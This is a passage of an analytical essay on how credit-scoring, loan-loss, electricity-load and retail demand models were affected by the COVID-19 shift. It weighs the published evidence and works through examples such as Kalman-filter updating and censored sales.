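If each dollar of debt counts as a case, the three groups in their table give an AUROC for auto loans of about 0.85 with the updated scores and 0.79 with the 2019 scores. For credit cards, the values are 0.76 and 0.70. The updated scores, which cover the pandemic, ranked debts better than the 2019 scores did, so payment relief can't have destroyed their ability to rank borrowers.

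But this comparison favours the updated scores because they were about a year old, while the 2019 scores were nearly four years old. Newer information should predict better in any period. A fair test would compare scores from 2021 with equally old scores from, say, 2017. The table also can't show whether ranking got worse within a group, such as between two borrowers who both scored 640.

A more specific concern is that scores were too high for people whose scores had recently risen. In *The Role of Credit Scores in the Recent Rise*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) followed people who had scored below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. Before the pandemic, this group's card delinquency followed a similar pattern to the whole population's. Afterwards the gap between them widened and stayed wider. This suggests that a score of 620 reached during the pandemic meant more risk than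 a 620 reached before it, but does not prove it, because they did not compare people with equal scores.

*The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”*, from VantageScore, which produces a competing credit score, does compare borrowers with equal scores. It finds that default rates in each score band were lower for scores from September 2020 through 2022 than for scores from 2017 or 2018. The company has an interest in this result. The period also includes many months of payment relief, so some borrowers who would normally have counted as defaulters did not. The finding is consistent with a model that overestimated risk for those two years, but it is weak evidence about people who took out loans just before relief ended.

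*A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) finds that delinquency began rising in the third quarter of 2021, and that card and auto delinquency had reached or passed pre-pandemic levels by early 2023. Both had roughly levelled off by the third quarter of 2025. Inflated credit scores are only one possible cause of the rise. Monthly car payments rose by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023, and card lenders had relaxed their standards. A borrower whose score was accurate in 2021 could still have defaulted in 2023 because the car cost more.

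Lenders eventually extended more credit to people whose scores had improved. Zhang and Ding found that consumers who moved from near-prime to prime gained $8,193 in card limits by early 2023, compared with $5,269 for those who stayed near-prime. They do not claim that the higher scores caused the difference. But if some of the improvement in scores was temporary, the error could have affected lending decisions long after the spring of 2020.

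### Loan-loss models and the defaults that did not come

Banks use a second kind of model to estimate how much they will lose on loans they have already made. In a common design, the expected loss is:

expected loss = probability of default × share of the balance lost × balance

The probability of default rises with unemployment, U:

P(default | U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bU)))

Suppose a bank has $100 million in card loans and loses 80% of the balance when a borrower defaults. At 4% unemployment, its model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, for a loss of $2.4 million. If each extra point of unemployment multiplies the odds of default by about 1.1 (b = 0.1), unemployment of 14.8% raises the prediction to 8.3% of borrowers and a loss of $6.7 million.

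Unemployment in 2020 was much higher than at its peak after 2008, so a credit model built on the intervening years had to extrapolate. The past records also came from recessions in which people who lost their jobs received much less help. In 2020 the government sent stimulus payments and expanded unemployment benefits, so the same unemployment rate led to fewer defaults. This is concept shift, and it occurred whether or not credit files recorded defaults correctly.

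The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits at US banks, publishes the banks' combined accounts. A provision is the amount that a bank charges against its income to build its reserve for bad loans, and a negative provision releases part of the reserve. Net charge-offs are loans written off, minus any money recovered. Noncurrent loans are those at least 90 days late or on which the bank no longer counts on receiving interest. The figures, in billions of dollars, come from the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2020* and the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2021*:

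| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions | 55.1 | 132.2 | −31.0 |
| Net charge-offs | 52.2 | 54.1 | 27.4 |
| Reserve at year end | 123.9 | 236.6 | 178.2 |
| Noncurrent loans at year end | 95.4 | 128.5 | 99.7 |

Provisions more than doubled in 2020, while charge-offs hardly changed. In 2021 charge-offs halved, and the banks released $31 billion from their reserves.

The near-doubling of the reserve is a poor measure of the models' error. Provisions minus charge-offs account for only $78 billion of the $113 billion increase. Much of the rest probably comes from a new accounting standard, current expected credit losses (CECL), which most of the largest banks adopted in 2020. CECL requires banks to reserve for losses over a loan's whole life, so reserves at these banks would have risen even without a pandemic. In 2021, the release and the charge-offs account for the entire fall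 in the reserve from $236.6 billion to $178.2 billion.

Relief also delayed some defaults, but the 2021 figures make it unlikely that this delay was the main reason charge-offs were low in 2020. The CARES Act did not require card lenders to offer forbearance, yet card charge-offs in the last quarter of 2020 were 40% lower than a year earlier, which suggests that many cardholders really were paying. The banks were partly right, since noncurrent loans rose by about a third in 2020.

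Even so, the totals can't show that the models failed. A provision combines a model, an economic forecast and staff judgement. If the forecast assumed that unemployment would stay near 15% and it fell instead, the model may have worked correctly. A bank can tell whether the model or the forecast was wrong by running the spring 2020 model again with the unemployment rates that actually followed. If it still predicts far too many defaults, the model's link between unemployment and default was wrong, but if the predictions are about right, the error was in the forecast.

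### Correcting a loss estimate by hand

An overlay is a manual adjustment to a model's output to account for something the model leaves out. The bank in the example above might keep its model's estimate of $6.7 million and subtract $3 million because staff expect government support to prevent almost half of the defaults.

Changing the economic forecast is different because it alters an input, from which the model calculates the consequences. Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi (2021), in *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning*, note that the size of the shock forced banks to amend the forecasts they use under IFRS 9, the international accounting rule for expected losses. A bank that changes the forecast and also adjusts the model's output can count the same effect twice. If the new forecast already assumes lower unemployment because of government support, deducting again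 for fewer layoffs makes the reserve too small.

A bank may also need overlays in opposite directions. A loss model that uses both unemployment and payment history will overestimate risk for people who can keep paying because of government payments, and underestimate it for people on forbearance whose files show no missed payments. The two errors can cancel out, leaving the bank with about the right total reserve but too much of it for borrowers who are paying and too little for those who are not. Separate overlays for borrowers on and off payment relief would avoid this.

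The size of a deduction should also depend on whether support prevents defaults or delays them. A stimulus payment may let a borrower pay off a debt, while forbearance leaves the debt in place. An overlay for forbearance should therefore shrink as agreements expire, and the bank has to decide in advance which figures would justify removing it. The bank also needs to store the model's original estimate with the adjusted one so that it can later check which was closer to actual losses.

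### What the Bank of England's survey measured

The strongest sign that banks themselves saw problems is the Bank of England's August 2020 survey. It covered 26 banks, 17 from the UK and nine from abroad, that held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of them, or roughly nine banks, reported harm to their machine-learning models. Bholat and colleagues add that 8%, or about two banks, reported an improvement.

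The 88% covers all the banks in the survey, so the nine that reported harm could hold a minor share of the country's bank assets if they were small. The survey also counted banks rather than models, so a bank with one slightly worse marketing model counts the same as a bank whose loan approvals had collapsed. Banks could report only whether an effect was small or large, and their answers reflect their own perceptions. The survey therefore shows that about a third of these banks believed the pandemic had harmed their models, but it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy or money they lost.

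It also does not show that the affected models were credit models. UK banks also used machine learning to detect financial crime and deal with customers. Bholat and colleagues interpret the harm as the likely result of rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, and think that models needed recalibration. The timing is a reason for caution, because by August 2020 a bank could know how a fraud or marketing model had performed since March, but it had hardly any defaults with which to check its credit model. Some of the 17 or so banks that did not report harm may not have been able to see it yet.

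The Bank concluded that firms need more continuous monitoring and validation instead of one-off tests. For credit models, this helps only if the monitored figures still measure what they used to.

### What a lender could have seen in 2020

Defaults would have come far too late to show whether the models were failing during the shock. A score from March 2020 predicts whether a borrower will default by March 2022. The CARES Act allowed up to a year of mortgage forbearance, later extended, so a homeowner who stopped paying in April 2020 might not appear as 90 days late until July 2021. Lenders often use shorter delays, such as payments 30 days late, as an early warning, but relief removed those from the files too.

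Checks on the inputs could have shown little change. Driscoll and colleagues report that the share of people with subprime scores fell from about 23% to 18% during the pandemic. That is a change of roughly 0.02 on the population stability index, a common measure of how far a distribution has moved, and many lenders would not investigate a value below 0.1. Finer checks would have found larger changes, especially in card utilisation and among the lowest scores. But every change was toward lower risk, so an alarm set to detect rising risk would not have gone off.

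The most useful check compares a loan's reported status with its balance. Kowalik and colleagues' method of finding "current" mortgages whose balances had stopped falling works from May 2020, once three months of data are available. By September, 5.2% of households with one mortgage were in this group, and about 10% of those with the lowest scores. A lender does not need to wait three months for its own loans, because it knows who has paid, but for other lenders' loans the balance is the only clue. The method would be less useful for credit cards, where a steady balance may mean that the customer keeps spending.

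People understood the problem before it could show up in default data. The CFPB issued guidance on the reporting rules on 1 April 2020, so a lender could have known immediately that "current" was about to change its meaning. Goodman and colleagues warned in April 2021 that payment history had probably become less reliable, and the New York Fed gave a similar warning in May. Delinquencies began to rise only in the third quarter, so any signal based on them would have come after these warnings.

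Lenders had become more cautious long before that. The Federal Reserve (2022) found that new auto loans to people with the lowest scores fell sharply at the start of the pandemic and stayed low, while lending to people with higher scores recovered. Goodman and colleagues report that applicants with low scores became much less likely to get new credit. Neither study identifies a lender that stopped automated approval or a cause of the tightening. Raising the minimum score would have had the same effect on lending without stopping automated approval. Too few loans could have defaulted by then for lenders to have measured a loss of accuracy, so fear of a recession is a more plausible reason.

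The UK's Bounce Back Loan Scheme let businesses apply for loans without any check of their creditworthiness, but not because a model had failed. The government guaranteed 100% of each loan. Businesses submitted more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. Bholat and colleagues say that banks were later using machine learning to find the riskier loans they had made.

These decisions affect any later test of a credit model. US lenders turned away many of the riskiest applicants in 2020, and nobody will learn whether those applicants would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. A test that used only the auto loans made that year would cover an unusually safe group of borrowers, and payment relief had also altered their default record.

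## Correcting forecasts when the outcome is known the next day: electricity demand

Electricity demand forecasters find out within about a day whether they were right, because meters record the load, the total power that customers are using at a given time. A lender might have to wait two years to learn whether a credit score from March 2020 was right. Load also measures demand completely, because a working grid supplies everything its customers draw, whereas a shop's sales can't show how much more people would have bought from full shelves.

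Grid operators can store very little electricity, so they have to match generation to demand continuously. They forecast demand a day ahead, for every hour or half-hour, and use the forecast to decide which power stations should run. If the forecast is too high, the operator has to pay power stations it called on and did not need, according to an official at MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, quoted in *Power forecasters struggle to find grid’s ‘new normal’* (Tomich, 2020). If the forecast is much too low, the operator may have to find extra generation in a hurry.

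PJM, which manages the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, forecasts load from the weather, the season, holidays, the day of the week, the time of day and historical patterns, according to T&D World's *PJM Interconnection Likens COVID-19 Demand Impact to a Snow Day*. Électricité de France (EDF), the main French supplier, uses a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input:

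load = constant + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + … + random error

*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) describes a version with 48 such models, one for each half-hour of the day. The inputs are the day of the week, the time of year, several temperature measures, and the load at the same time one day and one week earlier.

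### Weekdays that resembled weekends

A model can normally use the day of the week as a proxy for whether offices, schools and factories are open. During lockdown, most of them were closed on weekdays too. Obst and colleagues found that daily load curves in France and Italy came to resemble those of a normal Saturday. PJM compared Monday 16 March to a snow day, when people stay at home and get up later.

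The drop in demand varied over the day. *Impacts of COVID-19 on NYISO Demand* (Alonge, 2020) reports that on weekdays from 30 March to 3 April, load on the New York State grid, which NYISO operates, was 12.6% below its expected level at 7 a.m. but only 1% below at midnight. In New York City, where offices and shops use a large share of the power, load was 17.8% below its expected level at 8 a.m. Cutting the forecast by the same percentage for every hour would therefore have made it wrong for most of the day.

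This is concept shift, because a Tuesday at a given temperature now had a different load than before. A test for changes in the inputs would have had little to detect, since a lockdown changes neither the calendar nor the weather. The only input that changed was recent load, which is the outcome from a day or a week earlier.

A model that uses recent load can still be wrong during a lockdown because it also applies the usual change from one day to the next. Suppose Monday's load is normally 25% higher than Sunday's. If the load on a lockdown Sunday is 44 GW, the model forecasts 55 GW for Monday, but with workplaces closed, the load reaches only 48 GW. When Obst and colleagues let their model relearn how each day's load depends on the previous day's, the weight on the previous day's load fell for working days, most of all for Mondays, and rose for weekends.

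Most errors were therefore overestimates of demand. The French models forecast too much at the start of lockdown, and the MISO official told Tomich in April that "we've been overforecasting". He was already worried that forecasts would be too low once businesses reopened.

### What grid operators reported

Published estimates of the fall in load use different baselines. Degremont and Beeker (2020), citing the French transmission operator RTE, put load in the first two weeks of lockdown 15% to 20% below that of a typical March. Enedis, which runs most of France's local networks, compared actual load with its model's estimate of load without a lockdown and found a fall of about 10%. Load fell by 18% to 20% for businesses on its medium-voltage lines and for small and medium-sized firms, but did not fall for households and the smallest businesses combined. The Swiss regulator ElCom reports that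 Italian consumption was about 30% lower at the start of April than in early March, but the arrival of spring may explain some of that drop.

Electricity demand fell less in the United States. NYISO's chief executive estimated that demand in New York fell by nearly 8% in late March and early April, after adjusting for weather (T&D World's *New York ISO Sees COVID-19 Demand Drops of up to 18%*). CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020) reports average reductions in California of 2.4% on weekdays and 1.1% at weekends from 23 March to 26 July.

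The clearest comparison of forecast errors comes from France. Obst and colleagues, who work for EDF, say that this type of demand model normally has an error of around 1%, but that the error rose to around 5% in the first few weeks of lockdown, so experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. PJM and MISO also acknowledged larger errors.

Britain's day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand beat their benchmark in April and May 2020. National Grid ESO's *ESO Forward Plan 2020-21 Monthly Reporting* (2020) gives an average error of 598 MW for April, against a benchmark of 654 MW, and 535 MW for May, against 546 MW. The operator credits its "preparations", which it does not describe, for avoiding the large errors seen elsewhere in Europe. The British figures are for forecasts as issued, after any correction by staff, so they don't show how accurate the underlying model was on its own. They also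 begin after the worst of the change in demand. The operator's *2019-20 End of Year Report Evidence Chapters* (2020) lists COVID-19 among the unexpected difficulties of forecasting demand in March.

The five dates are only partly recoverable, even here:

| | France | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The shift begins | 16 March | Week of 16 March |
| Errors begin | 16–17 March | Week of 16 March |
| A signal crosses its limit | No published limit | No published limit |
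| A person notices | Within the first few weeks | By 13 April |
| The organisation acts | Within the first few weeks | After 13 April for the forecasting system |

France's official lockdown began at midday on 17 March, but Obst and colleagues start their test period a day earlier because behaviour had already changed. On 16 and 17 March, the fixed model's root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 3,005 MW, up from 1,085 MW over the previous six and a half months. Anyone comparing the forecasts with actual load would have seen the difference by 18 March.

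New York's grid operator had noticed the forecast errors by the date of Alonge's slides at the latest, and the slides still list updates to the day-ahead forecasting system as a next step. *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions* (Alonge and Edelson, 2020) shows that by 29 June the operator was comparing its production model with a separate "COVID model". Staff may well have adjusted forecasts by hand much earlier. Lead time can't be calculated for either place, and it means less here than for a sepsis model, because the signal is the forecast error itself and the forecasters themselves watch it.

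### Updating a model after every error

Retraining a model from scratch takes far more data than a few days of lockdown provide. Obst and colleagues instead kept the curves from the old model and let the weight on each one change. In their state-space model, fₜ is the list of curve values for time t and θₜ is the list of ten weights:

yₜ = θₜᵀfₜ + εₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ηₜ

The load is yₜ. The random error εₜ has variance σ², and ηₜ, with covariance Q, is the amount by which the weights drift between observations. Nobody can observe the true weights, so the Kalman filter, a method from 1960, keeps an estimate mₜ and a measure of its uncertainty, Pₜ. It first makes a forecast and calculates the forecast's variance, Sₜ:

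forecast = mₜᵀfₜ

Sₜ = σ² + fₜᵀPₜfₜ

Once the load is known, it updates both quantities:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + (Pₜfₜ / Sₜ) × (yₜ − forecast)

Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − PₜfₜfₜᵀPₜ / Sₜ + Q

The size of the correction depends on how uncertain the weights are compared with ordinary noise. If Q is zero, the filter treats the weights as constant, and each new day changes them less. If Q is large, the filter adapts quickly but also reacts to chance errors.

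A single weight is enough to work an update by hand. In this invented case, the old model forecasts 60 GW for 8 a.m. every weekday, and lockdown reduces the load to 54 GW from Tuesday. The weight starts at 1, with P = 0.0001, σ² = 0.36 and Q = 0.00005. Then:

S = 0.36 + 60² × 0.0001 = 0.72

new weight = 1 + (0.0001 × 60 / 0.72) × (54 − 60) = 0.95

new P = 0.0001 − (0.0001 × 60)² / 0.72 + 0.00005 = 0.0001

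Wednesday's forecast is 0.95 × 60 = 57 GW. Because P has returned to its starting value, each further day also halves the error. The interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which should contain the load 95% of the time:

| | Weight | Forecast | 95% interval | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1.000 | 60.0 | 58.3–61.7 | 54 |
| Wednesday | 0.950 | 57.0 | 55.3–58.7 | 54 |
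| Thursday | 0.925 | 55.5 | 53.8–57.2 | 54 |
| Friday | 0.913 | 54.8 | 53.1–56.4 | 54 |

A forecaster who knows that lockdown starts on Tuesday can prepare the filter for a break by raising P beforehand. With P = 0.001, one day's error moves the weight to 0.909 and Wednesday's forecast to 54.5 GW.

The example also shows why one weight is not enough. By Saturday the weight has fallen to about 0.91, so if the old model forecasts 50 GW, the corrected forecast is 45.3 GW. That is far too low if weekend load has hardly changed. Weather can cause the same problem. CAISO found little or no reduction in the evening peak on warm days in May, so a correction learned in cooler weather would have made the forecasts for those evenings too low.

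### How much adaptation helped in France

Obst and colleagues trained their models on French data from January 2012 to August 2019 and tested them on three later periods. The figures are average percentage errors:

| | 1 Sep 2019 – 15 Mar 2020 | 16 Mar – 15 Apr 2020 | 16 Apr – 7 Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed additive model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Past load only (ARIMA) | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
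| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Model adjusted with Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted mixture of all models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

The ARIMA model's error rose by about a third in the first month of lockdown, while the fixed additive model's error more than tripled. But the ARIMA model was still less accurate than the additive model in all three periods.

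The Saturday model was less accurate than the fixed model even in the first month of lockdown, so weekday demand had not simply become like Saturday demand. It still improved the mixture, which weights each model by its recent accuracy. The Saturday model forecast too little demand while the others forecast too much, and adding it reduced the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

A filter can correct a model only after the model has made errors, so for the first days Obst and colleagues used data from Italy, whose lockdown began a week earlier. They measured how the Italian model's coefficients had changed, scaled the changes to France and applied them in advance. This reduced the root mean square error on 16 and 17 March from 3,005 MW to 1,984 MW. The advantage did not last, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption in the second month.

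The paper claims accuracy close to that before the pandemic. That is fair from mid-April onward, but in the first month the best mixture had twice its usual error. The test was also easier than real forecasting because it used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts and assumed that the load at the same time on the previous day was already known. An operator who forecasts tomorrow's load in the morning does not yet know this evening's load.

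### A competition in the following winter

An IEEE DataPort competition removed both advantages. Entrants had to forecast each hour of the next day using load data up to 8 a.m. on the current day, together with weather forecasts. The load came from an undisclosed place with an average consumption of 1.1 GW, and the test ran from 18 January to 16 February 2021. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, describe the winning method, which extends their French work. They applied several kinds of filter to four models. The table gives some of the average errors in MW, all after a further correction based on the latest 24 hours of data:

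| | Fixed | Break in March 2020, no drift | Constant drift | VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past load only | 14.6 | 27.9 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Linear regression | 22.8 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Additive model | 22.7 | 28.4 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| Neural network | 16.7 | 35.4 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

Allowing a break but no drift had worked well in a 12-week test in France. Ten months after the break, however, it made three of the four models worse than leaving them alone. With no drift (Q = 0), the filter gives data from the first lockdown as much weight as last week's, so it averages over conditions that no longer exist. To avoid a related problem, PJM tried to stop its near-term algorithm from using pandemic data at all, according to RTO Insider's *load forecasting*.

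The constant-drift filter did best, but it needs a rate of drift fixed in advance, and de Vilmarest and Goude chose that rate using data from 2020. VIKING (Variational Bayesian Variance Tracking) did almost as well without a fixed rate. It estimates both σ² and Q as it goes, so a series of large errors can make it adapt faster. A mixture of 28 forecasts had an error of 10.9 MW, about 1% of average load.

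The team's actual entry, which they changed by hand several times during the month, had an error of 10.84 MW. On 8 February, for example, they relied on a single model because it had done best the week before and seemed good on Mondays. Keeping their initial method throughout would have reduced the error to 10.51 MW. A difference of 3% over 30 days is weak evidence against manual correction in general, and by January 2021 there was no sudden change in demand that a person could have known about and corrected for. The result does suggest that a few days of good performance are a poor reason to switch models.

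### Whether the intervals still contained the load

An operator that knows a forecast is uncertain can keep spare generation ready. The models in both papers produce a variance for each forecast, but neither paper reports how often the resulting intervals contained the true load. De Vilmarest and Goude used quantiles of the forecast distributions, such as the value that load should stay below 90% of the time, only as extra forecasts in their mixture.

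The average errors allow a rough estimate of how often a 95% interval would have contained the load. If the fixed French model's errors followed a normal distribution before lockdown, the interval would extend 1.96 × 1,085 ≈ 2,130 MW either side of the forecast. In the first month of lockdown, the root mean square error was 2,961 MW. An interval of the old width would then have contained the load about 53% of the time if forecasts were as often too low as too high. They were mostly too high, which reduces coverage further. If a constant excess accounted for two-thirds of the average squared error, coverage would have been about 43%.

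The ordinary Kalman filter does not solve this problem, because its formula for P contains the inputs but not the load. The interval is therefore no wider after a huge error than after a tiny one. In the worked example, Tuesday's load is seven standard deviations below the forecast, yet Wednesday's interval has exactly the same width and misses again. These errors are confident in the sense that the forecast gives the operator no sign that it may be wrong. Specifying a break in the filter widens the interval, but only briefly. VIKING can widen it after large errors, as can methods that set the width directly from recent errors, including some forms of conformal prediction.

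### Quick outcomes and attentive staff

Load forecasters had two advantages over hospitals and lenders in 2020. They learned the outcome within a day, and someone was responsible for checking the error every morning. The French results help separate the effects of the two, because a Kalman filter needs the outcome but no attentive staff. Without any input about the lockdown, the filter reduced the first month's error from 4.83% to 3.66%, so quick outcomes were valuable on their own. When a person also supplied the date of the break, the error fell to 2.73%, a further reduction nearly as large.

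In Britain, by contrast, attentive staff had to wait for the outcome. National Grid ESO also forecasts, a month ahead, the charge that covers the cost of balancing the grid. Its forecast for April was 22% too low, but better monitoring could not have prevented the error, because the forecast dates from 13 March, before lockdown. The operator made its May forecast in early April, when lockdown had begun and demand was changing continually, and reports that this forecast was 38% too low. According to slides from NESO, as the operator is now called, it had slightly lowered the volume of electricity it expected but still used the normal forecasting model, with no additional costs for COVID-19. It published a new forecast in early May, once April's costs were known.

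The comparison is imperfect because balancing costs depend on wind, prices and network constraints as well as load, and are harder to forecast than load in any year. Still, the same organisation met its benchmark for day-ahead forecasts in April but only slightly changed its monthly forecast, although it knew about the lockdown in both cases.

The correction did not last, despite both advantages. In August 2020, as people changed their holiday plans, the average error in Britain's day-ahead demand forecasts was 510 MW, above the benchmark of 447 MW, according to Current±'s *National Grid ESO fails to hit benchmarks*.

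## Correcting forecasts when empty shelves hide demand: groceries and retail

Retailers also learn their sales within a day, but when shops ran out of toilet paper and flour in March 2020, sales no longer showed how much people wanted to buy. A forecaster who compared predictions with sales could therefore greatly underestimate the error in predicting demand.

### Why sales understate demand

Demand is censored when the records show only part of it. In a shop, the stock sets the limit:

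sales = the smaller of demand and stock

Suppose a model forecasts demand for 100 packs of toilet paper, the shop stocks 100, and customers want 300. The shop sells 100, so the measured error is zero, although the forecast was 200 packs too low. If the shop retrains the model on these sales, it trains the model to forecast 100 packs when customers want 300. This resembles the outcome redefinition in credit files. Sales of 100 packs reflected demand in January but only the available stock in March, though nobody had changed a reporting rule.

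Censoring also lowers forecasts in ordinary times. If demand is equally often 80, 100 or 120 and a shop stocks 100, average sales are 93, because the shop can't sell more than 100 on the busiest days. If it then stocks 93, average sales fall to 89, and after enough rounds it stocks about 80, although demand still averages 100. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) calls this a "spiral-down" effect. Shops normally hold some spare stock, which slows or prevents the spiral.

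To correct sales records for hidden demand, a shop has to know when each product was out of stock. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides hourly sales and stock data from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. Fewer than 2% of products were usually out of stock after the 6 a.m. delivery, but 26% were by 8 p.m. The researchers kept the recorded sales for hours when a product was available and estimated demand for the other hours. Forecasts based on uncorrected sales were 7.37% too low on average, and the correction removed nearly all of that bias.

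Nobody can observe true demand during a stockout, so Wang and colleagues tested the estimates by hiding sales recorded while the product was in stock. That works if customers behave similarly whether or not the product is in stock, which is doubtful during a panic. A shop that sells all 100 of its packs in the first four hours of a twelve-hour day might estimate demand at 300. That could be too high, because worried customers come early, and someone who tries three shops for one pack adds to the estimate at all three.

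### Ordering for a peak that has passed

A model makes the opposite error when it treats stockpiling as lasting demand. If households use 100 packs a week and buy 300 in each of two weeks, they have four weeks' supply left over. Sales could then fall to almost nothing for a month. A model that averages the last four weeks, two normal and two of stockpiling, would order 200 packs for the first week of that month.

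Correcting for empty shelves can make this worse. If the shop sold only 100 packs in each peak week and its software correctly estimates demand at 300, the forecast is again 200, even if customers have stocked up elsewhere. Uncorrected sales would have given a forecast of 100. Forecasters need to estimate past demand and judge separately whether it will recur.

Search data avoid part of the problem because customers can search for products that are out of stock. The Amazon data in Heaven's MIT Technology Review article come from Nozzle, a consultancy that advises Amazon sellers on advertising. In the week of 12 to 18 April, the top ten searches were still all for masks, disinfectants, hand sanitizer and paper products instead of the usual phone cases, chargers and Lego. The data are good evidence of the sudden shift in late February, but they don't measure forecast errors. They may also exaggerate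 how long demand lasted, since people who can't find a mask search again the next day.

The article's evidence on automated ordering is weaker, coming from one unnamed company that supplies sauces and condiments to retailers in India, whose inventory system failed when bulk orders arrived. The source is an executive at Pactera Edge, a consultancy that was helping companies with such problems. Gizmodo quotes the same executive on panic buying, so its account is not independent. Futurism's summary of Heaven's article describes an online retailer whose AI ordered stock that no longer matched sales, but gives no name or figures. Counting this retailer as a second case would be unwise.

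These reports may overstate or understate the problems because of the companies' commercial interests. Pactera Edge, which sells repairs, told Heaven that "automation is in tailspin". Featurespace reported few problems with the fraud models it sells.

### How Instacart predicted what was on the shelf

The fullest account of a retail model in 2020 comes from Instacart, a US grocery delivery company. Customers order through its app, and contract workers called shoppers collect the goods from ordinary stores. Instacart doesn't own the stock, so it has to predict whether a shopper will find each item.

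Instacart's availability model scored every item in every store from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of finding the item, according to two Instacart developers quoted in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Instacart*. Retailers sent stock information only about once a day, according to an Instacart engineering post, so the model also used each item's purchase history, the time of day and the day of the week. Its most direct evidence came from shoppers, who marked items as found or not found. When a score was low, the app asked the customer to choose a replacement in advance.

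*How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, Fortune, 2020) reports that these predictions became increasingly inaccurate from mid-March. A metric of items found in stores fell from 93% to 61%, which alerted the engineers that they needed to retrain the model. In a 20-item order, that is a rise from one or two missing items to about eight.

This is the clearest account from 2020 that credits a tracked measure with revealing the problem. Vanian calls the figure a measure of the model's accuracy, but it probably measured item availability. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Instacart’s Frantic Dash From Grocery App to Essential Service* describes an internal "found rate", the share of cases in which the exact item is on the shelf where it should be. That rate was usually above 90% and dropped to 60% in late March, so the two articles almost certainly describe the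 same measure.

A found rate can fall even if every prediction is right. If the model correctly gives toilet paper a 20% chance of being found and customers order it anyway, shoppers will fail to find it four times out of five. To show that the model was wrong, Instacart would have to compare the found rate with the average score of the same items. If 61% of the items were found, an average score of 0.92 would mean that the model was badly overconfident, while an average of 0.62 would mean that its scores reflected the shortage.

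Instacart has not published that comparison for 2020, but it said in a later post that the model had trouble keeping up with changing stock and that the gap between predicted and actual availability grew. The 32-point fall mainly measures how empty the shelves were, so the evidence that the model failed is the company's own statement.

### Whether the metric came first

The published accounts allow only a rough order of events:

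| 2020 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Executives see unusual demand for toilet paper and canned vegetables | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| Beginning of March | Items found drop by nearly 30% | Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* |
| From mid-March | Predictions become less accurate, and the metric falls from 93% to 61% | Vanian |
| Late March | Found rate is 60% | Bloomberg Businessweek |
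| May | Found rate is about 75% | Bloomberg Businessweek |
| Early June | Metric is about 85% | Vanian |

The dates in the second and third rows differ by about two weeks. The earlier date comes from an interview with Instacart's chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, who may have been speaking loosely. Alternatively, the decline may have started in early March and become severe later. None of the accounts includes a limit Instacart had set for the found rate, or the day an engineer first reacted to the decline.

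People had also noticed the errors before the metric could register them, because it is calculated from shoppers' reports. A shopper who marks toilet paper as not found has already seen the empty shelf. Customers noticed too, when their orders arrived incomplete or when the app suggested printer paper in place of a brand of toilet paper. An undated Instacart notice, *New Updates and Support for the Shopper Community*, tells shoppers that they do not need to contact customer support when everything in an order is out of stock, so support staff had presumably been getting such calls.

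The found rate can't have a positive lead time if a shopper's first missing item counts as noticing the failure. A more useful test is whether the rate fell before anyone realised that the predictions were wrong across many stores, which one shopper could not know. It may well have. Even with only 10,000 ordered items a day, chance alone would rarely push a rate of 93% below 92%, so a fall toward 61% would have been obvious within a day or so. But executives had been watching unusual demand since mid-February, and the date of the first complaint to reach the engineers is unknown. Judged by the same standards as the other cases, the claim of "tipping off" rests on a company's recollection, told to a journalist within three months and supported by two percentages.

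### Fresher data and a smaller selection

Instacart began to score items every hour instead of every two to four hours. Hourly scoring doesn't retrain the model, and it helps only if the inputs are fresh. Instacart later acknowledged in a post that shoppers' reports took several hours to reach the old system, so even a new score could reflect what was on the shelf hours earlier.

The company also made the model rely on more recent data. Vanian reports a change from several weeks of data to at most ten days, while Instacart describes a cut from 30 days to a week or even three days. An invented example shows the cost. Shoppers look for an item twice a day in one store. They used to find it 95% of the time, but for the last three days the chance has been 30%:

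| Data used | Observations | Expected found rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 88.5% | ±6 points |
| 10 days | 20 | 75.5% | ±14 points |
| 3 days | 6 | 30% | ±37 points |

The longest window produces a precise score, but for conditions that no longer exist. The shortest window's score is right on average, but so noisy that it could fall anywhere from near zero to above 60%.

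Instacart later rebuilt the model in three parts to avoid choosing a single time window. The first part calculates an item's general availability from the most local and recent records that provide a large enough sample. For bananas, that may be a week of records from one store, and for a rare product, 180 days from across the country. The second part estimates how far recent conditions differ from that baseline. The third uses the latest report from the shelf and the usual restocking time. It covers only about 1% of items, because the others have no report from the past ten hours.

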